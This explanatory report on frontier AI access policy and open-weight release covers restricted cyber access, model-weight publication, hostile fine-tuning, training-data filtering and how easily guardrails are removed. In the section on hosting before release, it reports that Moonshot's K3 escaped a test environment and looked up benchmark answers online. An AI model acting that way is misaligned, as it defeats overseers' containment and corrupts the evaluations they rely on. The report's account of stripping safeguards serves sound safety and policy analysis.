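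Defenders outside the access programs have been frustrated. Many defenders have met high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). In *Cyber blocks*, a thread on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, a developer of security apps complained that Claude blocked most prompts and that Cursor offered no way to apply for verification. In *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, on OpenAI's forum, a user reported losing access a day after approval, with no explanation. Two complaints are little evidence of how often this happens, but the rules do exclude some defenders, since a freelance tester working alone cannot apply for Anthropic's Red Team Access, however good their record.

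Selective access also gives a few companies a lot of power over an industry in which they compete. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes them as a new power centre that helps decide which defenders get the best tools. One of the factors OpenAI weighs is an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which seems likely to favour well-known firms. Anthropic runs its own security product, Claude Security, on Mythos 5.2, but does not yet accept applications from companies whose customers would prompt the model directly. Anthropic cannot vet those customers, which is a decent safety reason for the restriction, but a rival security company could reasonably wonder whether it also protects Claude Security from competition.

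The case for restriction is strongest for writing exploits and weakest for finding and fixing flaws in one's own code, so developers should keep that defensive use as open as they can. They could also publish how many applicants they reject, explain each rejection, and let someone outside the company hear appeals. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be the best place for work like Glasswing.

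### An access decision, step by step

Suppose a company has finished a hosted model called Heron. Its framework has High and Critical levels like OpenAI's, and its testers report the following results, which are invented for this example.

| Test | Heron's result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, refusals counted as correct | 47% | High threshold: 31% |
| Biological design | 0.38 | Critical threshold: 0.60 |
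| Weakly defended cyber range | 7 of 10 attempts | Best downloadable model: 1 of 10 |
| Well-defended cyber range | 0 of 10 attempts | Critical if the true success rate is 10% or more |
| Harmful hacking requests answered, safeguards on | 2 of 400 | Company's limit: 4 of 400 |
| Harmless coding requests blocked | 3% | Previous model: 1% |

Heron's biology capability is High, well short of Critical. The company decides to block the public from getting detailed laboratory help with dangerous pathogens, but to allow ordinary biology questions.

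Heron is also far better at hacking than anything a criminal can download, so it adds real risk, and the company rates that risk at least High. Its ten failures on the harder range are weak evidence that it can't succeed there, because a model with a true success rate of 10% would fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time. The testers run 20 more attempts, and all of them fail. A model with a 10% success rate would fail all 30 attempts only about 4% of the time, so the company settles on High. It plans to repeat the test whenever it gives Heron better tools.

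The company next reviews the safeguards, which let through two answers in 400. That 0.5% failure rate is within the limit and would not by itself have delayed the launch. But the company also checks whether the failures have a common cause, and finds that both came from the same jailbreak, which works on many other requests. It postpones the launch by three weeks, fixes the weakness and has a different team test again.

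The company then lets anyone with an account use Heron to write code and to find and fix flaws in code. Individuals and organisations that pass an identity check can also use it to confirm whether a flaw in their own systems is exploitable. Only 50 vetted organisations, with at most 20 users each, can use it to develop full attacks for authorised tests, and the company reserves 15 of the 50 places for firms with fewer than 50 employees. Vetted biology laboratories can apply for help with specific projects, but nobody can get help designing a new pathogen.

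The 3% of harmless coding requests that Heron blocks will cause most of the complaints. If customers send ten million such requests a day, the safeguards will wrongly block 300,000. The company accepts this for the first month, publishes the figure, and assigns staff to reduce it.

For the 50 organisations, the developer keeps records for 30 days and has a person review every serious alert within 24 hours. It will add more organisations only as fast as it can hire reviewers. Before launch, it practises switching off attack development for one user, one organisation and one country while everyone else keeps working.

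## The debate over publishing model weights

Only the company behind Heron had the model's weights, so it could reverse any of its decisions. It could drop one of the 50 organisations, tighten a classifier or take the model offline. If it had published the weights, anyone with the hardware to run Heron could have used the same abilities, including people who would have failed the identity check. Some developers still publish their weights, for good reasons.

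### The case for publication

A hospital that wants a model to summarise patients' records can run an open-weight model on its own computers, so the records never leave the building. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists health care and finance among the fields where this matters most. The hospital could also fine-tune the model on its own data, or for a language the large developers neglect.

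Open-weight models are also often cheaper. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a full-length attempt at The Last Ones, the simulated company network, cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far as the other two, but many ordinary tasks don't need the best model.

Businesses that depend on a hosted model can lose it without warning, whereas nobody can switch off a downloaded model. Fable 5's customers lost access for nearly three weeks in June 2026 because of a dispute between Anthropic and the US government. Downloaded models also let researchers repeat an old experiment on exactly the same model, while companies regularly retire hosted ones. Kapoor and colleagues add that when a few companies host all the good models, those companies alone decide what the models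 may say.

Some safety research is impossible without the weights, because people who study how a model works internally need to see and alter its parts, which an ordinary hosted service does not allow. Part of AISI's research relies on open-weight models. A company can give selected researchers deeper access to a hosted model, but the company then chooses who may look for its mistakes.

Defenders may have the most urgent need for open weights. A security team handling a break-in may not want to send confidential files to an outside company, and it needs a model that won't refuse partway through. A freelance tester who cannot apply for Anthropic's Red Team Access can download an open model immediately. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports Moonshot's argument that open weights help more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that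 get little attention.

These benefits shrink as models grow. A small hospital can't run a model with trillions of parameters, so it would have to rent one and send its records to an outside company. It would still benefit from having a choice of providers, but the privacy argument is strongest for small models, which are usually also less dangerous.

### The case against publication

Opponents start from the same facts. If nobody can switch off a downloaded model, nobody can take it away from a criminal either.

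A developer cannot undo the publication of a model's weights, but it can host a model now and publish the weights later. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats this asymmetry as a defining feature of the problem. It gives a developer that is unsure of a model's risks a reason to wait. Developers often should be unsure, since even a laboratory trial with 153 people could not rule out that models more than doubled novices' success. A published model can also become more dangerous over time as other people fine-tune it and build better tools around it.

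Publishing a model's weights also deprives its developer of evidence of misuse. Anthropic could uncover the dating-app fraud because it had records of what its customers' software was doing. If the studio had used a downloaded model, the model's developer would not have had those records.

Guardrails offer little comfort, because only one capable person has to remove them before everyone else can download the altered copy. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to judge a model by what the most capable misuser could make of it. OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss unusually carefully in 2025, but hundreds of copies without guardrails have appeared since, according to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*

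Supporters of publishing weights can fairly reply that hosted models fail too, since GAO investigators got attack plans out of four of them. But a company that hosts its model can fix a failure, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, and ban the person responsible. Opponents are right that this is a large difference, provided the company monitors for misuse.

### The marginal-risk argument

Neither case establishes the marginal risk, which is how much risk one more release adds. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues made this the central question of the debate.

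The method used by Kapoor and colleagues has six steps. An assessor names the threat and the likely attackers, describes the risk that exists without open-weight models, and describes the existing defences. The assessor then looks for evidence that open-weight models increase that risk, considers how easily defenders could respond, and states the assumptions behind the answer. Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of the analyses incomplete. They added that an incomplete study may still be right.

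The method can favour publication or count against it, depending on the type of misuse. In their own analysis, Kapoor and colleagues found a low marginal risk for automated searches for software flaws, since attackers already had free tools and defenders could use the same models. They found a considerable marginal risk for fake sexual images of real people, because open-weight image models had made these easy for anyone to produce and the victims had no good defence.

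A developer can rely on a low marginal risk only if, among other things, attackers can actually use the alternative. Publishing a model equivalent to a hosted one adds a great deal of risk if the hosted model's safeguards usually work, and less if they are weak.

Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would continue to have better access than attackers to the best tools, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. In 2024, they knew of no evidence that criminals had used open-weight models to automate the search for software flaws. Models have since become so much better at hacking that their low estimate of the risk needs redoing, though the method still works.

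The comparison must also cover more than the last release, or small increases can add up unnoticed. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026, shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the company's results on its own test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
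| Kimi K3, Moonshot's model from July | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts to hacking data | 90.5% |

On this test, K3.1 Pro solves no more tasks than DeepSeek's model, but more than twice as many as the model Moonshot published three months earlier. If DeepSeek then judges its next model against Moonshot's, the increases can add up across companies too. Tse and colleagues want developers to review the total increase periodically. Developers could see it by comparing new models with a fixed baseline, such as the best open-weight model of a year ago.

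A sound estimate of marginal risk isn't enough to decide whether to publish a model's weights. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method for estimating this risk provides no way to weigh it against the benefits, and that the method misses dangers nobody has thought of.

### "Someone else will publish anyway"

Developers sometimes argue that withholding a model's weights is pointless because a rival will soon publish an equally capable model. The strength of this argument depends on how long the rival takes, and AISI has measured that delay for hacking.

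In July 2026, AISI compared two open-weight models with older hosted ones. On 70 short tasks, each testing a particular hacking skill, GLM-5.2 did about as well as hosted models released four months before it. On longer simulated attacks, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI put the gap between open-weight and hosted models at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025. The 7-month figure is based on only a few simulated networks, and AISI thinks its set-up slightly underestimated the open-weight models. The comparison covered only hacking. An earlier AISI estimate, using outside data, put the gap in general ability at 4 to 8 months.

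Open-weight models went on to match the big jump in hacking ability that hosted models had made that spring, which had been uncertain at the time. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's model equalled Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks, though neither completed the hardest one. K3.1 Pro did this even though Moonshot had deliberately reduced its hacking skills. Anthropic had given Mythos 5 only to vetted partners in June. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights about five months later, in November, so anyone with enough computing power could then have similar abilities without being vetted.

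Those who argue that someone else will publish an equivalent model have been right, though it has taken about half a year. This strengthens the case for publishing much more for some developers than for others. Moonshot trails an open-weight rival on its own hacking test, so withholding K3.1 Pro would have denied criminals very little. If OpenAI published GPT-6.2 Astra now, criminals would probably get a model that capable months earlier than they otherwise would.

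Defenders can fix many flaws in half a year, and a developer that publishes early leaves them less time to do so.

The argument also becomes weaker the more companies use it. Only a handful of developers can train models this capable. If each publishes because it expects the others to, the prediction comes true partly because they all believe it. A joint commitment or a law could stop this, which would be much harder if thousands of companies could train such models.

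### Expected deaths from an engineered pandemic

*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, a forum post written soon after the release of Claude Opus 4 in 2025, is the most explicit attempt to put numbers on the debate for biological weapons. It compares a world where developers publish models that can significantly help amateurs make such weapons with one where those models stay behind good safeguards.

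The author thinks publishing the weights would raise the yearly chance of a pandemic like COVID-19 by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points, and puts COVID's death toll at about 30 million. A 0.1% chance of 30 million deaths is 30,000 expected deaths a year. That average reflects very rare pandemics that would kill millions, with no deaths in most years.

The post's own estimate is higher, at around 100,000 deaths a year "with a lot of uncertainty". If a pandemic killed 30 million people, the added chance would have to be about 0.33% to reach that total. The author also expects that a few pandemics could be much worse than the typical one and that early attacks could inspire imitators, either of which would raise the average.

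The table varies the inputs. The last row uses the author's guess that removing virology data from training might cut the risk by a factor of two or three. The changes in the other rows are only illustrations.

| What changes | Added chance per year | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1% | 30 million | 30,000 |
| Very few terrorists try | 0.01% | 30 million | 3,000 |
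| Early attacks inspire many imitators | 1% | 30 million | 300,000 |
| Health services contain the outbreak | 0.1% | 3 million | 3,000 |
| The virus is deadlier | 0.1% | 100 million | 100,000 |
| The developer removes virology data | 0.033–0.05% | 30 million | 10,000–15,000 |

The least certain number in the estimate is the 0.1% added chance of a pandemic each year. It would be right if ten people a year seriously tried to start one and the model gave each an extra one-in-ten-thousand chance of succeeding, but nobody knows whether ten is right. One reader of the post objected that terrorists have many cheaper ways to kill large numbers of people and rarely try them. The author agreed that there are few potential bioterrorists but thought a small number of slightly competent attempts would be enough.

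It is also uncertain which models the calculation covers. The author thought it quite plausible that some models of the time could already help amateurs this much, but the laboratory trial that summer found no clear benefit to novices. For a model that helps them less, the added chance might be close to zero.

The number of deaths that publishing a model would add also depends on whether equivalent models are well guarded. If one is already available for download, another adds few deaths. If a rival would publish an equivalent in 4 to 7 months (AISI's gap for hacking, which may not hold for biology), publishing today causes between 10,000 and 17,500 expected deaths in total, rather than 30,000 every year. The rival's publication therefore only partly excuses publishing now.

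The author values 100,000 deaths a year at $100 billion to $1 trillion, using $1 million to $10 million per life. To outweigh that, publication would have to make the world economy roughly 0.1% to 1% larger than if the same model were available only as a hosted service. The author doubts it would. With 30,000 deaths instead, the required gain would fall to about 0.03% to 0.3%, which is easier to imagine. Özcan and colleagues cite an estimate that open-source software adds about 2.2% to economies in the long run, but they found little evidence for open-weight models specifically.

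On these grounds alone, the author would oppose publication. But the author also considers the risk that future AI systems escape human control. The author puts the chance of that at roughly 30%, and expects about a fifth of humanity to die from this and related causes. Open weights might reduce the danger by helping safety researchers outside the big companies and by showing the public what AI can do. The author concludes that these benefits probably outweigh the deaths that publication would cause.

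A fifth of humanity is about 1.6 billion people, so publication would offset 100,000 deaths if it reduced that toll by one part in 16,000. If it increased the toll by the same amount, it would double the harm. The author acknowledges that open weights could also speed up the development of dangerous AI, and nobody has measured which effect is larger. The conclusion therefore depends on whether publication slightly raises or slightly lowers a very uncertain number. Someone who thinks a loss of control is unlikely, or that companies could give safety researchers better access to hosted models, should reach the opposite conclusion.

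Another reader said that safety researchers had hardly used the largest DeepSeek models and mostly worked with much smaller ones. The author replied that some researchers did use fairly large models and that more would. If the reader is right, developers could publish small models, offer the largest ones only as hosted services, and lose little of the benefit to research.

The author does not campaign for publishing model weights, and describes publication as "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain gain. The author also advises people who worry most about losing control of AI not to campaign against publication while models are at this level of ability. The author expects open weights to become harmful overall once models can greatly speed up AI research or spread and sustain themselves without human help.

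### Positions in between

Özcan and colleagues argue that developers have options between fully open and fully closed release. They want developers to publish a model only after credible evidence shows that they can control its risks, with stricter conditions for more capable models. For the riskiest uses, a developer might share weights only with verified users.

Tse and colleagues, from the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI and from Z.AI, which develops the GLM models, apply a similar idea by sorting models into three zones. A developer may publish a green-zone model in full, because the risk stays acceptable even if others strip its safeguards. It should release a yellow-zone model in stages or to restricted groups, and suspend the release of a red-zone model. Tse and colleagues set the limits lower than for hosted models because publication removes most of the later protections.

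It is hard to decide what counts as evidence that a model is safe to publish, and who should judge that evidence. Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned it for malicious tasks and concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. That was a better test than most developers run. But as Özcan and colleagues point out, existing models keep improving, so comparing new models with them sets a looser standard over time, and no outsider had to approve the decision. Within weeks of the release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without comparable evaluations.

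A delay is easier to check. Z.AI first gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners, then offered it more widely as a hosted model, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. A staged release works best against hacking, because attackers can't use flaws that companies have already fixed. It would do less against fraud, since potential victims are no harder to fool six months later. A delay helps against biological misuse only if somebody uses the time to build defences.

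Those defences could include stricter checks by companies that make DNA to order. The forum post's author thinks that much better checks could remove most of the risk from amateurs, though not the risk from models that can help design new weapons. Özcan and colleagues also want stronger security for power grids and other critical systems. Unlike developers' own measures, these defences also work against models that criminals have already downloaded.

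Tse and colleagues would base the acceptable level of model ability partly on how well society can absorb the harm. But developers do not run DNA companies or power grids, so they can promise that society will adapt without having to do that work themselves. Published weights also reach every country at once, including those with the weakest defences, so a developer that uses this approach should say whose defences it is relying on.

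### Where the developers stand

Developers had to take sides publicly in July 2026, when reports suggested that US officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Nvidia organised an open letter defending open weights. Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and IBM were among the signatories (Davison, 2026, *Anthropic lays out its position on Open Weights*). OpenAI and Google joined days later, but Anthropic did not (Masnick, 2026, *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*).

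Almost everyone involved had money at stake, including Nvidia, which sells the chips that run these models, and Anthropic, which has never published a model's weights. Their arguments still deserve an answer.

Moonshot publishes its largest models, but AsiaOne reports that the company said in October it would try not to publish weights that push forward "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is a real restriction if "absolute frontier" means the best downloadable model, and the cuts to K3.1 Pro's training data were enough to keep it below DeepSeek's score. If the phrase means the best model of any kind, Moonshot could publish nearly anything, because its models trail the best hosted ones.

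Mistral, a French company, published the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October. It says it wants to release the world's most capable models openly, so that organisations can "own, customize, and control their AI". Mistral promotes Large 4 to security teams and reports that the model refuses 96.6% of malicious hacking requests. That figure applies to the model as released, not to altered copies.

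Amazon published Ergo on December 1. It says it did so to give customers control, because buyers want to run a model on their own hardware or adapt it to their own data (Amazon, 2026). Amazon also resells Anthropic's hosted models, so it earns money from both published and hosted models.

Meta was an original signatory of the letter and has published model weights for years. However, Özcan and colleagues note that in 2025 it published its most advanced models without a public assessment against its own safety framework.

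OpenAI supports open weights in principle and has published the weights of gpt-oss, but it offers its strongest models only as hosted services. Its release of GPT-6 Astra depended on user checks and safeguards that would not work if the weights were published, so signing the letter committed it to little.

Anthropic says it has "never advocated for a ban" on open-weight models. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Dario Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, calls such models a public good when they lack dangerous capabilities. He wants compulsory testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or hosted, as well as action against distillation and tighter controls on chip exports. He doubts that wider access automatically helps defenders more than attackers, according to a Chinese news report by 李 (2026), *Anthropic 否认支持禁止开源权重 AI，呼吁加强安全测试*.

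Masnick thinks this amounts to banning everything that makes open-weight models good. Whether he is right about the testing depends on what a model must do to pass. Most open-weight models would pass a test that only limited dangerous abilities. But if a model had to keep its guardrails after hostile fine-tuning, probably none of today's open-weight models would pass, and the test would effectively ban them.

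## Preparing an open-weight model for release

A developer cannot recall published weights, so it must do most of its testing and protective work before release. A dangerous mistake can spread fast. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) puts downloads of the larger version of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model from August 2025, at more than three million a month.

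### Testing the worst case

Attackers can alter an open-weight model after its release. Developers have often reported how readily the finished model refuses harmful requests, but this describes only the version they publish. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI describe training gpt-oss for biological and cyber harm before its release to see how dangerous an attacker could make it. They did not publish the altered versions.

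They assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training software and at least $1 million to spend on computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. Few criminals fit that description, but this is still the right attacker to plan for, because one such person could share the altered model with everyone else.

The researchers made a version of the model that almost never refused, with little loss of general ability. They also trained one version further on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking, with 264 practice challenges. They compared these with o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had rated below its High threshold in both fields. For biology, they used a copy of o3 without refusals, to represent what a persistent attacker might get from a hosted service.

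The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. It remained worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at that skill. On four more tests, which the non-profit SecureBio helped run, the altered model scored about the same as o3 on average. It scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1, a leading open-weight model of the time, when both could use a browser.

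The extra training barely improved the model's hacking. Scores on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. On five small simulated networks, every model failed every time unless the researchers gave it hints. The altered model mostly failed for mundane reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach too early. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve three-quarters of the professional-level ones. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but on a live network they would probably attract attention.

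OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives two reasons for release. First, OpenAI tested whether an attacker could train the model to High ability in biology and chemistry, or in hacking. Its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even OpenAI's own training tools had not achieved this. Second, OpenAI judged that publication would not significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology, because another open-weight model already scored about as well on most of the tests.

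The researchers gave hostile training only to gpt-oss, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could get from the other open-weight models, and therefore overestimated what gpt-oss added. But their training data was fairly small and included no previously unknown flaws in real software, so a better-prepared attacker might have got further. The baseline also changed during the work, because two of the rival models, Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out after SecureBio had finished its analysis.

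The conclusion about gpt-oss still holds. Criminals can now download much better models, so gpt-oss adds less risk than it did at launch. The same reasoning would not show that those better models are safe to release.

In mid-2025, OpenAI judged that even its best released models were well below High in hacking, so gpt-oss was, unsurprisingly, below High too. By late 2026, an open-weight model could break into a simulated company network unaided. A developer that asks OpenAI's first question about a leading open-weight model today should expect the answer to be yes for hacking and at least suspect the same for biology, where OpenAI began treating a hosted model as High in July 2025.

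The answer to the second question can still be reassuring, because several open-weight models now have similar abilities. OpenAI never had to decide which question mattered more, since both answers favoured release, but a developer today may find that its model is dangerous and yet no worse than its rivals. Wallace and colleagues anticipated this and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

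The hacking result is also weak evidence about newer models. Specialist training could do little for a model that managed its time badly and struggled with its tools. Current models can work on a task for hours, so the same training might improve them much more.

Developers should still copy the method. But a small company may lack OpenAI's training tools, and a weak attempt at hostile training will make any model look safe. Such a company would do better to have a more experienced outside team do the training.

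### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

An attacker can easily restore knowledge that a model has learned to withhold, but teaching it something it never learned should take more work. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance*, a study from the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They trained several models from scratch on the same material, but for some models they first removed text about biology relevant to weapons.

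Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, about 400 times fewer than Kimi K3. The researchers' filter flagged documents containing at least two words from a list of specialised terms. In the strictest version, they discarded all the flagged documents, about 8% of those in the main stage of training. In a gentler version, they ran some of the flagged documents through a small classifier and kept those it classified as harmless. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing as the training.

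The filtered models did much worse on questions about the missing biology, and no better than guessing on the harder of two question formats. Their scores in other subjects did not fall noticeably.

The researchers then tested the filtered models as an attacker would, by retraining them on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filtering had removed. The models substantially resisted this retraining through 10,000 steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. Protections added after training had lasted less than a tenth as long.

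This is the best evidence that any protection can survive in published weights, but the attack used only two high-end chips for about 17 hours, which would probably cost less than $200 to rent. The attacker that OpenAI imagined could spend at least 5,000 times as much. The models were also small, and the tests used written questions to measure what the models knew, not how much practical help they could give. Nobody knows whether larger models, which learn more from each example, would need much stricter filtering.

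Filtering also failed when the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt. The filtered models lacked facts about biology but could still interpret text about it, so they did well. An attacker could therefore get around the filter by supplying the right papers or connecting the model to a search engine.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that such an attacker could use the search engine without the model, so the model would add little. That is reasonable if the attacker only needs a fact, but less reassuring for a large model that can compare twenty papers and suggest why an experiment failed, since novices can't easily get that help from a search engine. On a hosted service, the same weakness is useful because the operator could offer a filtered model to everyone and supply the missing material only to vetted biologists.

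OpenAI had less success with filtering. It removed some hazardous biology from gpt-oss's training data and cut several biology datasets by about half. The model still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability that OpenAI had trained without those cuts. This may be partly because a model can still learn a fact that appears in half as many documents.

Casper and colleagues conclude from these mixed results that filtering works best when a developer removes a whole technical field. It seems to work poorly on narrow scientific topics and on tendencies such as refusing harmful requests. They do not settle whether it can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders use nearly the same skills. Casper and O'Brien also led the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, so they are not neutral about filtering, but their review reports its failures too.

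### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried filtering out hacking material in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is its earlier model K3 with a lot of further training. Moonshot noticed that the model became steadily better at attacking software as this training grew. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the company attributed the skill partly to security material mixed into general training data and partly to security exercises among the tasks the model practised. Moonshot removed the security material from both and kept the general coding tasks.

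Its exploit test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the core of the Linux operating system. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control.

Without the filtering, the further training would have raised the score from K3's 33.3% to 90.5%. The released model scored 81%, so the filtering reduced the gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. An attacker using the released model would fail to exploit about 19 out of 100 such flaws, compared with about 10 without the filtering.

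The filtering probably achieved so little because it came late. O'Brien and colleagues filtered their data from the start, whereas Moonshot started from K3, which had already learned whatever its own training data contained. Attacking software also depends heavily on ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. A developer that wants a model to be bad at hacking may have to filter from the start and accept weaker programming ability.

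Moonshot deserves credit for measuring the effect and publishing a modest result. Maier calls the comparison rare and suggests asking other developers for the same. But the comparison covers only the model as Moonshot trained it. An attacker could retrain the published weights on security material, which is easy to find. The score of 90.5% gives a rough idea of what that retraining might recover.

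AISI published its comparison of K3.1 Pro with Claude Mythos 5 on December 8. It switched off Mythos 5's safeguards and used K3.1 Pro as released. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, gives the detailed results:

| Simulated network | What the model faced | K3.1 Pro | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | A small company network with antivirus on every machine; the model starts inside | 3 of 10 attempts succeeded; average of 20 steps out of 23 | 2 of 10 succeeded; average of 19 steps |
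| Doing Life Advanced | Stronger protections; the model starts outside with no password | 1 of 10 succeeded | None of 10 succeeded; the best reached step 21 of 23 |
| Zero Energy | No planted route and no known weakness | None of 12 succeeded | None of 12 succeeded |

A difference of one success in ten attempts could easily be chance, so these results don't show that K3.1 Pro is the better attacker. Each of its successful runs cost about $42. An attacker would also pay for failed runs, and if those cost the same, each success would cost about $140 on the first network and $420 on the second, still very little compared with the ransoms extortionists demand. As in AISI's earlier tests, nobody was defending the networks.

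AISI did not separately test exploit writing, the skill Moonshot had measured, and had no unfiltered build for comparison. The filtering may therefore have helped in ways these results can't show, but it did not keep K3.1 Pro below the level of a model that Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release in June.

K3.1 Pro also refused none of AISI's tasks, so the testers didn't need a jailbreak or an altered copy. They used the model through an online service, which apparently did not stop the attacks either. A model that doesn't refuse such tasks is useful to defenders, but guardrails would at least have deterred people who lack the skill or patience to remove them.

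Later releases will probably be harder to prepare. AISI expects open-weight models to match today's best hosted models during 2027, according to Faisal. Those hosted models include GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI rates Critical for hacking.

### Protections meant to survive retraining

Researchers have tried for years to build safeguards that an attacker can't remove with further training, and have mostly failed. The UK AI Security Institute says that people can remove current safeguards in minutes with a few dozen training examples. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed earlier work and found that existing techniques consistently failed within several hundred training steps, often fewer.

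Thousands of text models altered to disable their safeguards are already available, according to Casper and colleagues. Altered image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

These failures seem to happen mainly because training added at the end changes how a model responds but leaves most of its knowledge in place. An attacker only has to change the responses back, which takes far less data than teaching the model the subject. Some newer methods try to disrupt the knowledge itself. In *Deep Ignorance*, one of the best resisted several kinds of attack but quickly stopped working when the model was retrained, even on harmless text. A company that adapted such a model to its own documents could therefore remove the protection without noticing.

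Attackers can also inspect every weight of an open-weight model and try as many attacks as they like on their own computers, where nobody can see the failures. They could not do this with a hosted service. A developer can test its protections only against the attacks it has thought of, and some published protections held up in their inventors' tests but failed when other researchers tried harder.

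Stronger protection can also make a model worse. O'Brien and colleagues did not test one well-known method because it was expensive and because earlier studies had found that it resisted retraining poorly and damaged the model's writing. Businesses want open-weight models partly because they can retrain them, so a protection has to block harmful retraining without blocking useful retraining.

Casper and colleagues accept that enough retraining will undo any safeguard, so they think developers can only hope to make the retraining burdensome. That is worth trying, but the effort that would deter most criminals may not deter one skilled enthusiast, who could undo the safeguard alone.

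Models with both filtered training data and a protection added after training resisted several attacks better than models with only one of the two, but no combination in the study withstood every attack. Developers should add post-training protections because they cost little and stop some people. When deciding whether to release a model, however, they should assume an attacker has already removed those protections, and should count filtering only for the benefit that remains after an attacker has made a serious effort to retrain the model.

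### Hosting the model first

Before publishing the weights, a developer can offer the model as a hosted service for a while, see how people try to misuse it, and fix the problems this reveals. Seeing little misuse during this period does not show that publication is safe, because serious attackers may wait for the weights. The hosted period is more useful for finding problems that nobody thought to test for.

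Such problems can surface too late to fix before release. In August 2026, after Moonshot had published K3's weights, the model escaped from a test environment and looked up a benchmark's answers online, Constantin reported.

Moonshot hosted K3.1 Pro for less than two weeks before releasing its weights. The company made the model available on October 23 and promised the weights by November 4, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported them on Hugging Face on November 5. UK AISI published its results almost five weeks later. In July, UK AISI and CAISI had published a quick assessment of K3, a less dangerous model, before its weights came out.

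Twelve days is too short for much of the important testing. The laboratory trial with novices took eight weeks, not counting recruitment and analysis. Moonshot also made it awkward to stop if testers found something alarming, because it named a release date at launch. A developer could instead promise to publish the weights once particular tests are complete, and write down beforehand which results would make it delay or cancel. For example, it might decide to keep the model hosted rather than release its weights if a version trained for harm reaches High in biology, regardless of what rival models can do.

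Outside testers need a copy of the weights, kept under tight security, so that they can try hostile training themselves. An account on the hosted service would show them only how the unaltered model behaves. The UK AI Security Institute considers audits with full access to the weights one of the two most important measures for open-weight models, along with careful selection of training data. OpenAI arranged part of such an audit for gpt-oss when SecureBio helped test versions that OpenAI had already altered. A full audit would also have let outsiders choose the method of attack, in case OpenAI had missed a better one.

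The developer should then publish what everyone found. Casper and colleagues complain that developers often leave out how much data they filtered and how much computing power they used to do it, which makes it hard to learn why filtering worked for one model and failed for another. Developers can publish results without showing attackers how to misuse the model. Wallace and colleagues described their hostile training only in broad terms, but gave enough detail about the imagined attacker, the tests and the scores for readers to judge the conclusion.

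### Signs that a developer skipped a step

Outsiders usually have to judge a release from the developer's own announcement and safety report. A gap in these doesn't prove that the developer skipped the work, and a small translation model hardly needs a million-dollar test. For a model close to the best available, though, these signs should prompt questions:

- The safety report gives refusal rates but no results for a version without guardrails. The developer may never have tested what an attacker could make of the model.
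- The report mentions hostile training but not its budget or methods in even general terms. If a weak attempt failed, a stronger one might succeed.
- The developer compares the model only with rivals, and never with a fixed level of danger.
- The developer says it filtered harmful data but does not say how much, or compare the model with an unfiltered one. Moonshot published that comparison, but its announcement says little else about its training data.
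- The outside testers used only the hosted version, or had a few days for work that takes weeks.
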